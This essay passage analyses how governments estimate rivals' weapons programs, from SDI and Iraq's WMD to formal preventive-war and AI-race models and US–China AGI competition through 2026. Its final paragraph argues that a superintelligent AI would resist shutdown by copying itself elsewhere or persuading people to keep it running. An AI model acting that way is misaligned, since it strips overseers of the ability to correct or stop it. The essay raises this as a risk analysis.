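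The popular form of the first argument is that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up. For that to be true, SDI must have raised Soviet military spending substantially. Podvig finds no evidence that it did, since the Soviet response consisted largely of paper studies and older projects. Military spending was certainly a heavy burden, at 15 to 17 percent of the economy by some American estimates, but that figure covers the entire military. Yonas reports that Energia and Buran cost 16.5 billion rubles, but work on them began well before Reagan's speech. Moving money from the military to the civilian economy did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after Moscow had made its main decisions about SDI.

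A stronger version of the argument is that the Soviets feared the cost of an arms race in space. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. That fear probably made him more eager to negotiate, but it did not make him give in on SDI. Podvig concludes that the Soviets never considered trading cuts in strategic forces for limits on SDI. They wanted the cuts for their own sake and were prepared to wait for them until the United States changed its mind about missile defenses.

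Shultz called SDI "the ultimate bargaining chip", but the United States never exchanged it for anything. Moscow offered major concessions at Reykjavik in return for limits on SDI, and Reagan refused. Moscow later signed the INF Treaty without getting those limits. In his memoirs, Gorbachev credits his own reforms with ending the Cold War and says SDI prevented success at Reykjavik. The Soviet scientists who advised him, Evgeny Velikhov and Sagdeev, also denied that SDI brought down the Soviet Union. All three had reasons to play down the effect of American pressure, so the internal documents are better evidence than their recollections.

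The second school has a good case about particular agreements. The Soviets offered at Reykjavik to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but the treaty was not signed until fourteen months later. Linkage also held up strategic cuts until 1989. But START took almost two more years, so SDI was not the only obstacle. Linkage was a Soviet policy, and the Soviets could have dropped it earlier if they had trusted their own scientists. Reagan could also have ended the dispute by accepting a limit that would have required him to give up little.

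Lazzari prefers the third school. He argues that Gorbachev would most likely have tried to end the Cold War even without SDI, because of the Soviet economic crisis, domestic politics and other Western pressure. He dates the end of the conflict to the INF Treaty rather than to the revolutions of 1989 or the Soviet collapse in 1991. That definition gives arms control the largest possible role, but he still finds SDI secondary.

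The evidence supports him on SDI's importance, but it is less clear whether the effect was positive. SDI gave Gorbachev another reason to negotiate, but it also gave both sides something to disagree about. Podvig adds that it strengthened the Soviet officials who benefited from an arms race. On balance, SDI probably delayed arms cuts that Gorbachev already wanted.

### Did the United States fake its tests?

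In 1993 former Reagan administration officials told a newspaper that the Pentagon had run a program, with Weinberger's approval, to deceive the Soviets about missile defense. Scientists who had worked on the project said the Army had rigged a crucial 1984 test to keep congressional funding. Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny approving the deception, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*.

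The test was the last of four in the Homing Overlay Experiment, in which an interceptor tried to find a dummy warhead by its heat and collide with it. Congress asked the GAO to investigate. The GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed part of the charge, that the Army had planned to deceive the Soviet Union in the first two tests, in 1983, to influence arms talks. But the plan did not affect the outcome of either test, and investigators found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress when it reported that the fourth test had succeeded.

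Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, reportedly called SDI the greatest sting operation in history. Yonas disagrees, saying that "there was no sting, there was no plan". He suggests that the CIA's practice of feeding false technical information to Soviet spies may have contributed to the alarming briefings Gorbachev received. Soviet military officials who wanted money for their own programs already had reason to exaggerate American progress.

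Some American officials saw the value of Soviet fears. Shultz remarked early on that SDI's greatest benefit might be that the Soviets would assume the Americans were close to a technical breakthrough. Before Reykjavik he advised Reagan to offer limits on SDI that would look like a large concession but would require the United States to give up almost nothing.

A faked test can win a better deal only if the president is willing to trade the program away. Suppose the Soviets think SDI has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and that success would leave them 100 units worse off. They should be willing to make concessions worth up to 10 units to stop it. If a faked test raises their estimate to 40 percent, they should be willing to concede up to 40. A president who privately values the program at 5 can then make a very good deal. But a president who believes in the program and values it at 60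 will not trade it for anything the Soviets would offer, so the faked test gains him nothing and leaves them more frightened.

Reagan wanted to build SDI and refused to trade it, so Shultz could not use Soviet fears of the program to get the concessions he hoped for.

Deceiving a rival can also mean deceiving one's own side. One officer told the newspaper in 1993 that the deception program had not been meant to fool Congress but that people had misused it. Even without misuse, the risk is hard to avoid, because a rival can read what officials tell their legislature about a test. To maintain the bluff, officials have to hide a failed test from lawmakers too, who then vote on funding for the technology with false information about whether it works.

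## 1981 to 2023: Iraq's weapons programs and the models of preventive attack and racing

By the 1980s, outside governments knew that a determined state could build a nuclear weapon, but they had to guess whether Iraq was trying to and how far it had got. The argument over the Strategic Defense Initiative, by contrast, was about whether a program known to exist would work. Governments misjudged Iraq's program in 1981, 1991 and 2003, and each mistake helped to cause the next. Scholars have since used Iraq to test formal models of when a state will attack a program it cannot observe clearly.

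### The strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The Israeli government believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. But according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the reactor was poorly suited to that purpose and Iraq's nuclear work lacked direction. France would probably also have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq making plutonium illegally.

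In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes from new Iraqi sources that the strike set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and by 1987 Iraq had begun work on the weapon itself, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

The strike slowed Iraq in one way, by forcing its scientists to take a harder technical route. Braut-Hegghammer still finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later, despite gross inefficiency. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done without the strike. But The National Interest describes the earlier political momentum toward a weapon as "inconsistent at best", so the strike probably made an Iraqi bomb more likely in the long run.

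The 1991 Gulf War, which began because Saddam had invaded Kuwait, stopped the program. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* points out that he might have had a bomb first if he had waited a few more years to invade. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes on nuclear facilities can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

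### The discovery of 1991

After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium electromagnetically. This method gives uranium atoms an electric charge and shoots them through a magnetic field, which bends their path. The radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-235, the kind needed for bombs, curves about 0.6 percent more tightly than uranium-238. At a radius of one meter, the two kinds land about 13 millimeters apart after a half-circle, and separate pockets collect them.

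The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb. It abandoned the method soon after the war because other methods needed far less electricity and labor, and it later published much of the technology. Western analysts therefore thought the method obsolete and watched for gas centrifuges, a newer technology whose specialized parts Iraq would have to import. The inspectors got their proof in June 1991, when they photographed Iraqi trucks carrying the equipment away from a military base.

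The analysts had fallen into mirror-imaging, assuming that Iraq would choose as their own country would. Electromagnetic enrichment is a bad choice for a country that can build something better and wants thousands of weapons, but Iraq wanted only a few, had plenty of oil money and could make much of the equipment itself.

This kind of mistake is common. Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates of foreign nuclear programs, writes in Good Authority that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. He also found that American and British estimates were right more than 90 percent of the time. American agencies have, however, tended to predict that more countries would get nuclear weapons than actually did. These findings are compatible because analysts who focus on what countries could do will expect too many programs but can still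 underrate the real ones, which governments hide.

### The invasion of 2003

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones. Iraq had no such weapons and no active programs, although Saddam Hussein had planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

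The surprise of 1991 was one reason for the error. The Butler review of British intelligence found in 2004 that, in some assessments, analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American analysts had reversed the burden of proof and wanted evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

Analysts also took Saddam's years of obstructing inspectors as a sign that he was hiding weapons. He obstructed them partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous.

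The intelligence agencies also failed to test their assumptions. The fullest official account is the Chilcot Report, the result of a long British public inquiry. In a review of the report, *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) notes that the agencies expressed too much certainty and exaggerated their sources' reliability. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, judged one source credible who described glass spheres filled with poison gas, even though it noticed that they closely resembled a weapon in the action film *The Rock*. The most important assumption was that Saddam would never disarm. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair shared it, so they made little effort to assure him that he could stay in power if he did.

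Iraq agreed in September 2002 to let inspectors return, but it cooperated with them only in the last month before the war. The inspectors found no weapons programs, yet neither American nor British intelligence agencies revised their estimates. Jervis thinks American analysts had realized by the end of 2002 that the war would go ahead whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious work. He is less sure that this was true of British analysts.

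Scholars disagree about how much of the error was honest. Rovner (2012) blames a collapse in relations between the intelligence agencies and policymakers, who pressed for worst-case conclusions. Chaim Kaufmann argues that evidence available before the war showed beyond reasonable doubt that Iraq had no active nuclear program. But Jervis wrote in 2010 that a "responsible judgment could not have been that the [WMD] programs had ceased" (quoted in *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*).

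The last two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Kaufmann wrote about nuclear weapons and Jervis wrote about chemical and biological ones as well. A nuclear program needs large, distinctive facilities, and inspectors reported in early March 2003 that they had found no sign of one. Political pressure better explains why the agencies ignored such reports than why they first suspected Iraq, since governments that opposed the war had suspected Iraq too.

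Jervis adds that if the weapons had existed, few people would have noticed the faults in the analysis. Governments rarely investigate estimates that turn out to be right, so the official record probably understates how often analysts reason this badly.

### How much a report should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a secret weapons program, and a source then reports that it does. The source makes such a report 80 percent of the time when there is a program and 20 percent of the time when there is not. In 100 such cases, 20 countries would have programs, and the source would report programs in 16 of them. The other 80 would have none, but the source would report programs in 16 of those too. Half of the 32 reports would be true, so the analyst should raise the estimate from 20 to 50 percent.

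The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if there is a program than if there is none. Each row of the table starts from a 20 percent probability that there is a program. The last row assumes that inspectors would miss a real program one time in five and would never report one that didn't exist.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if there is a program | Chance if there is none | New estimate |
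|---|---|---|---|
| A report from the source above | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A report from someone who would make it either way | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Reports from two independent sources | 64% | 4% | 80% |
| Two reports that both come from the same source | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| One report, after which inspectors find nothing | 16% | 20% | 17% |

Much of the evidence on Iraq belonged in the second row, because it would probably have appeared whether or not Iraq had weapons. An exile who wanted Saddam overthrown had reason to report weapons in either case. Saddam also had reason to obstruct inspectors in either case, as long as he wanted Iran to believe he had weapons. Analysts who treated obstruction as strong evidence of weapons assumed, without checking, that a disarmed Iraq would have cooperated.

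The experience of 1991 also gave analysts reason to start from a higher estimate and to put less weight on inspections that found nothing. An analyst who started at 60 percent instead of 20 would reach 86 percent after one report. If the analyst also thought that inspectors would miss a real program nine times in ten, the inspectors' failure to find one would lower an estimate of 50 percent only to 47. That assumed miss rate was too pessimistic by 2003, when inspectors had far more access than before the Gulf War. Team B had similarly discounted a lack of evidence in 1976, when searches for a Soviet system for detecting submarines found nothing.

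### Attacking a program that may not exist

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that a war like the one in 2003 can happen even if both governments are rational. In their model, a weaker state can invest in a weapon that would greatly increase its power, and a stronger state can attack first to prevent this. If the stronger state can see the investment clearly, its threat to attack deters the weaker one, and there is neither a weapon nor a war. If it cannot, the weaker state may be tempted to build in secret, and the stronger state, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

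A simple version, in which both states choose without seeing the other's choice, shows how often such attacks would be wrong. Suppose that building the weapon lowers the weaker state's payoff by 15, finishing it raises that payoff by 20, and an attack would destroy the program. Attacking lowers the stronger state's payoff by 10, and a finished weapon in its rival's hands would lower it by 40.

If the stronger state never attacked, the weaker one would always build, but if the weaker one always built, the stronger one would always attack. In the stable outcome, both are unpredictable. The weaker state builds a quarter of the time, and the stronger state attacks a quarter of the time. The stronger state then expects to lose 0.25 × 40 = 10 by holding back, the same as it would lose by attacking. The weaker state expects to gain 0.75 × 20 = 15 from building, the same as it spends to build. Because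 the two choices are independent, three out of four attacks hit a country that was not building. Debs and Monteiro call these wars "mistaken".

The result depends on the stronger state losing little from war compared with the harm it might prevent. If its losses from an attack were more than 40, it would never attack. Debs and Monteiro use this to help explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons program.

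The political scientist William Spaniel objects that poor information did not cause the Iraq war. A stronger state can often use concessions to persuade a weaker one not to build a weapon, and inspections reduce the concessions needed because they close the easiest routes to one. He adds that Saddam became more open once American troops had gathered in Kuwait. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, recalled Iraqi officials becoming "almost frantic" in their efforts to supply material. If Washington's problem had been a lack of information, Spaniel argues, it would then have tried to negotiate.

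In a reply published with Spaniel's article, Debs and Monteiro argue that Blix's reports at the time were ambiguous and that inspectors could never provide certainty. They add that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programs, it might have gone to war because it doubted that it could detect a future one. This is possible, but it makes their theory hard to test, since no inspection could remove a doubt about what Saddam would do years later. The failure to revise the estimates that spring favors Spaniel, because it suggests that Washington, though short of information in 2002, was by March 2003 making little use of the information it had.

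### Attacking when a program seems close to success

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a rival's progress toward nuclear weapons. A state that already has them bargains repeatedly with a rival that does not. The rival must master two stages to get the bomb, and how long each takes is partly luck. The nuclear-armed state sometimes learns which stage the rival has reached and sometimes learns nothing. Without an agreement, the rival keeps trying, and the nuclear-armed state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks.

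The stronger state grows more suspicious the longer it sees no bomb test and gets no useful intelligence. Suppose the rival has a 30 percent chance each year of completing the first stage and, after that, a 10 percent chance each year of completing the second. The stronger state should then put the chance that its rival has reached the second stage at 28 percent after one year, 60 percent after three and 94 percent after ten. But if the second stage is easier than the first, with a 50 percent chance of completion each year, the estimate never rises above 43 percent, because a rival that had reached it would probably have tested a bomb by now.

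Whether the stronger state attacks once it knows the rival has reached the second stage depends on what it would gain. Let everything the two states dispute be worth 1 each year, and suppose the following:

- The stronger state would win 0.8 of this in a war now, on average, but only 0.3 once its rival had the bomb.
- War costs the stronger state 0.05 a year and its rival 0.1.
- The stronger state values each year's gains at 90 percent of the year before.

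The stronger state gets 0.75 this year if it attacks now and could get as much as 1 if it doesn't, because a rival that expects to have the bomb soon will concede a lot in the meantime. Attacking therefore gives up as much as 0.25 right away, but it prevents a loss of power worth 0.5 a year. The stronger state must subtract the two sides' combined losses from war, 0.15, from that 0.5, because in peace it could demand concessions equal to what its rival would lose by fighting. That leaves 0.35 a year, or 3.15 over all future years. The attack is worthwhile if 3.15 times the rival's yearly chance of success is more than 0.25, so the chance must be above about 8 percent.

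This helps explain Bas and Coe's most surprising claim, that delaying a nuclear program can encourage proliferation. If sabotage cut the rival's yearly chance of building a bomb from 10 percent to 5, the stronger state would tolerate the program, and the rival would more likely than not have a bomb within 14 years. Better monitoring can also backfire. It lets the stronger state wait longer and start fewer mistaken wars, but waiting gives the rival more time to succeed. Under other conditions, better monitoring makes an agreement enforceable and prevents both war and proliferation.

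Bas and Coe find that estimates of a program's progress explain most of the historical cases, but neither attack on Iraq fits their model well. They assume that an attack ends the program for good, but the strike on Osirak led Iraq to intensify its program. They also assume that the rival is always trying to build a weapon unless an agreement stops it, so the stronger state can be wrong only about the rival's progress. In 2003 the United States was wrong about whether Iraq was trying at all, the error that Debs and Monteiro describe.

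### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

In the models of preventive attack, a program that fails does no harm to outsiders. Models of technology races add the possibility that the winner builds something it cannot control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

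A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster for some examples, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
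| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. In the first row, a team that lowers its safety by one percentage point gains one point in its chance of winning, but it also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of 0.5. Once teams learn where they stand, a weak team sees that it can win only by taking risks, and a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

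Disaster is also less likely when skill matters more, which the model represents with a higher maximum capability, and when the teams are less hostile. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. But it can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the first case resembled AI research in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Doubt about feasibility therefore made the race safer in their model. Such doubt probably reduces the danger less now that developers can compare their systems on the same tests.

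Their model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption for a race between two states and add a measure of how reliably a small lead turns into victory, called "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5, and the same lead gives 99 percent at a decisiveness of 50.

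This changes the conclusion about openness. When both states' capabilities are public, the states may compete less because they learn that they are far apart, or cut corners on safety because they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness exceeds about 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because each state's own caution then protects it less.

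They suggest that decisiveness is low early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and rises as this becomes clearer. A race could then become more dangerous just as doubts about feasibility disappear.

Roussel and colleagues model governments as choosing only between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, because they consider this closer to how governments decide. Their model also allows a loss of control to be worse than losing to the rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* looks at when a state that is behind will use a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state is not very capable, it waits until it has caught up. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger comes from the most advanced technology anyone has developed, and the paper examines how far competitors will push it before they stop.

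### Where the nuclear assumptions fail for AI

Bas and Coe assume that everyone finds out when the rival succeeds, for instance from a bomb test. They also assume that the stronger state knows what the stages are and roughly how hard each one is, which is reasonable if it has already built the weapon. Superintelligence might arrive without any clear test, and no government has built it, so none can say which stage a rival has reached or quantify its yearly chance of success.

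In the Iraqi cases, the main question was whether a program existed. Large AI projects are hard to miss, but their purpose can be unclear because the same computers and software can serve businesses, armies or an attempt at superintelligence. Bollfrass found, as reported in Good Authority, that intelligence agencies did worse on larger and more complex nuclear programs and on those that also produced energy, which suggests that AI projects would be hard to assess too.

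Both the stakes and the potential damage of an attack are larger with AI than they were with Iraq. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, the stronger state in the worked example above could expect to win nothing, instead of 0.3, once its rival succeeded. It would then attack if the rival's yearly chance of success were above about 4 percent, instead of 8. But the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq could not do. If the combined damage to both sides from war would exceed the value of the power at stake, the model predicts no attack, however likely the rival is to succeed. Sabotage might be less damaging than war, but it might only delay the rival, and software and expertise are easier to move or copy than a reactor.

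The nuclear models also include only one state trying to build the weapon, while the other already has it. The United States and China are both developing advanced AI, so an attack by either might look like an attempt to win the race, even if the attacker's aim was to prevent a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that bargaining models, in which states divide up what they dispute, suit such races badly because the winner may gain so much so suddenly.

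The racing models handle some of this better, but they assume that each team knows how safe its own system is. An AI developer may believe it has accepted a 5 percent risk when the true risk is 40 percent. The model would then predict the risk the developer believes it is taking, and the actual risk could be much greater.

People who expect a small lead in AI to grow into a decisive advantage also face a dilemma about openness. They expect what Emery-Xu and colleagues would call very high decisiveness, in which case two closely matched rivals might be safer not knowing how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and in their model the rivals would take more care than competition allows only if they had an agreement.

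## 2017 to 2026: what the United States and China know of each other's AI programs

Models of an AI race assume at least two teams that want to win. Many American officials and executives believe that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the United States does, but they had little evidence for this when they began saying it, and the evidence is still mixed. American companies, by contrast, openly pursue AGI and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, so Beijing has to judge whether they will succeed.

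### The American belief in a Chinese race

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's critical history of the idea, dates American fears of losing a race from that plan. The plan was good evidence of China's ambition, which was largely industrial. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a November 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, notes that the plan set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The article puts that at about $190 billion, less than the $224 billion that one forecaster expected the American market to reach in the same year. A government that expected to have a machine smarter than any person would presumably have set a higher target.

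Other claims went well beyond the plan. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded the story was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant government money, because private investment appears to be higher in the United States. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing.

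Under President Biden, the belief helped to shape policy. In October 2022 his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly out of concern about AGI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, officials increasingly believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting decisive advantage. These were forecasts about the technology, not evidence of what China was doing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected China to race for AGI, but by his own account it had not yet begun. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which was widely read in Washington, he wrote that China would have a clear path to competing "once the CCP wakes up to AGI".

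In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AGI "Manhattan Project" its top recommendation. Commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". An article in Obsolete found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, which has 344 endnotes, all of them in the parts recommending that the United States race to build it. The commission also defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task, so it would have been hard to tell when the project had succeeded. The article argues that the commission would have published solid evidence that China was racing if it had any, but does not conclude that China was not racing. The inference is fair unless the evidence was secret.

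The article compares the episode with the missile gap and notes that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had warned a Washington audience of a "compute gap" a week earlier. But the commission had weaker evidence than the forecasters of the 1950s, who could reason from a tested Soviet missile.

Better evidence came two months later, on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download and test. R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory was close behind the American ones, but not that Beijing wanted AGI. It also did not show that safety rules had held American companies back, though David Sacks, then President Trump's chief AI adviser, drew that conclusion when he praised Trump for revoking Biden's executive order on AI.

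By this time people were using the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to keep China behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Officials in the Trump administration disagreed about whether AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that losing AI to China would be the end, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks warned in June 2026 that China was eroding the American lead.

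Many of the people who promoted the race stood to gain from it, but that alone does not make them wrong. The critics are also less independent of one another than they appear, because three of their publications depend partly on the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him. He also co-wrote another well-known article against the race narrative, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his judgment that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

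### The case that Beijing wants adoption and self-reliance

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought current methods promising but probably inadequate. They also wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a large state investment in it. The leaders instead wanted economic growth from using AI widely and an end to China's dependence on foreign technology.

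Official documents mostly support them. China's main AI policy, called AI+, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a national goal. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, five times as many as in the previous one, and describes the aim as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. China has good reasons to want this, since its population has shrunk for four years in a row and 19 percent of its young people are unemployed.

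Beijing's decisions about chips are better evidence of its views on AGI than its plans are. After Washington relaxed its controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip makers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. It accepted slower progress in AI in exchange for more independence later. A government that expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world would probably have bought every chip it could.

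Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage by building models that need less computing power and memory. Some use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Others store the model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. Most of the leading Chinese developers give their models away. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that this is a bid for influence, because Beijing thinks the dominant AI power may not be the one with the strongest model. VandeHei, by contrast, reports that both governments are certain the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades. Neither cites a Chinese official on this point.

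The physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West, came back from meetings with Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024 and reported that they had no interest in an AI arms race. He described a "quiet confidence" that China could copy anything important within a few years and then make more money from it. The account is second-hand, since Obsolete took it from a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, but it is consistent with what Beijing was spending.

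This evidence mainly shows that nobody has seen a Chinese crash program, and its value depends on how visible such a program would be. Transformer treats centralized computing power as necessary for a serious state effort, and reports no concerted move toward it. Osaji points out that the new five-year plan centralizes control over where companies build data centers. This falls well short of putting the country's best chips into one project, but it would make such a project easier to start.

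### Chinese laboratories and self-improving AI

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies, and most of it dates from 2026. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. Americans who expect superintelligence soon usually expect it to come this way.

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a closed meeting in May 2026 at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he was devoted to building AGI. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were working on self-improving systems to close the gap with the Americans. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage path toward AI that improves without human help, under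 a title beginning "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

In the autumn, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), described self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling self-improvement "a very plain idea".

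The claim that nobody in China takes AGI seriously is no longer tenable, although Chinese executives have reasons to sound ambitious, especially to investors, and their budgets are still small by American standards. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, told Thompson that he was an outlier in thinking Chinese firms are more committed to AGI than most people believe. He also said that these firms see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard safety problems to the Americans and then build on the results. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory could follow an American one to the frontier without having done much safety work of its own.

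In mid-November 2026, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject he had seen in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

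The *Qiushi* article is evidence that people close to the leadership now regard very powerful AI as feasible and doubt that its owners could control it. It is much weaker evidence about whether China will race to build such AI, because a leadership that believed the warning could want either to build it first or to have everyone stop.

This evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and that the state supports AI in general but has not ordered a crash program. Companies lead the American effort too, so the absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project is less reassuring than it sounds. Chinese aims could also change quickly. In a comment in Obsolete, Gwern supposes that an American success would set off a Chinese emergency program within a year, because Beijing would then know that AGI was possible and feel compelled to catch up. If so, Americans who race because they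 fear a Chinese program could cause China to start one.

### How the American program looks from China

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on computing infrastructure for AI will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. These figures are public, so the Chinese government can learn them without spying, but it cannot tell from them whether the spending will produce superintelligence.

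Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to government officials, suspected in 2025 that AI would keep getting closer to the American goal of superintelligence without ever reaching it. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American approach to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. Americans, in his account, expect a general-purpose model to have a sudden moment of enlightenment and become godlike, while Chinese companies work more like craftsmen, improving one mine, port or hospital at a time. He suspects that the hope of superintelligence mainly comforts an American industry that is losing ground to Chinese competitors, and he expects the American AI bubble to burst before 2031.

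Some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote that some firms had found programming with AI less efficient than programming by hand, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. His financial argument could still be right, because investors can lose money on a technology that works. He draws a comparison with the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose shares collapsed even though the internet went on to change the world economy. A Chinese official would be making a serious mistake to take a fall in American share prices as proof that superintelligence was a fantasy.

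Soviet analysts of the Space Shuttle saw American spending that made no economic sense and inferred a secret weapon. Di infers self-deception from a similar pattern, which would have been the right conclusion about the Shuttle. But an under-response to AI could harm China far more than building Buran harmed the Soviet Union.

Doubts about losing control are also common in China. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many Chinese see warnings of AI catastrophe as remote and Western. In this account, Beijing could respond to a rogue system by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. Rendall and colleagues call the belief that one could just pull the plug a fallacy. A superintelligent system would have a strong reason to prevent a shutdown, since being switched off would defeat almost any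 aim it had, and it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. China's government can probably shut down its own networks more thoroughly than most governments can, but that would not stop copies running abroad.

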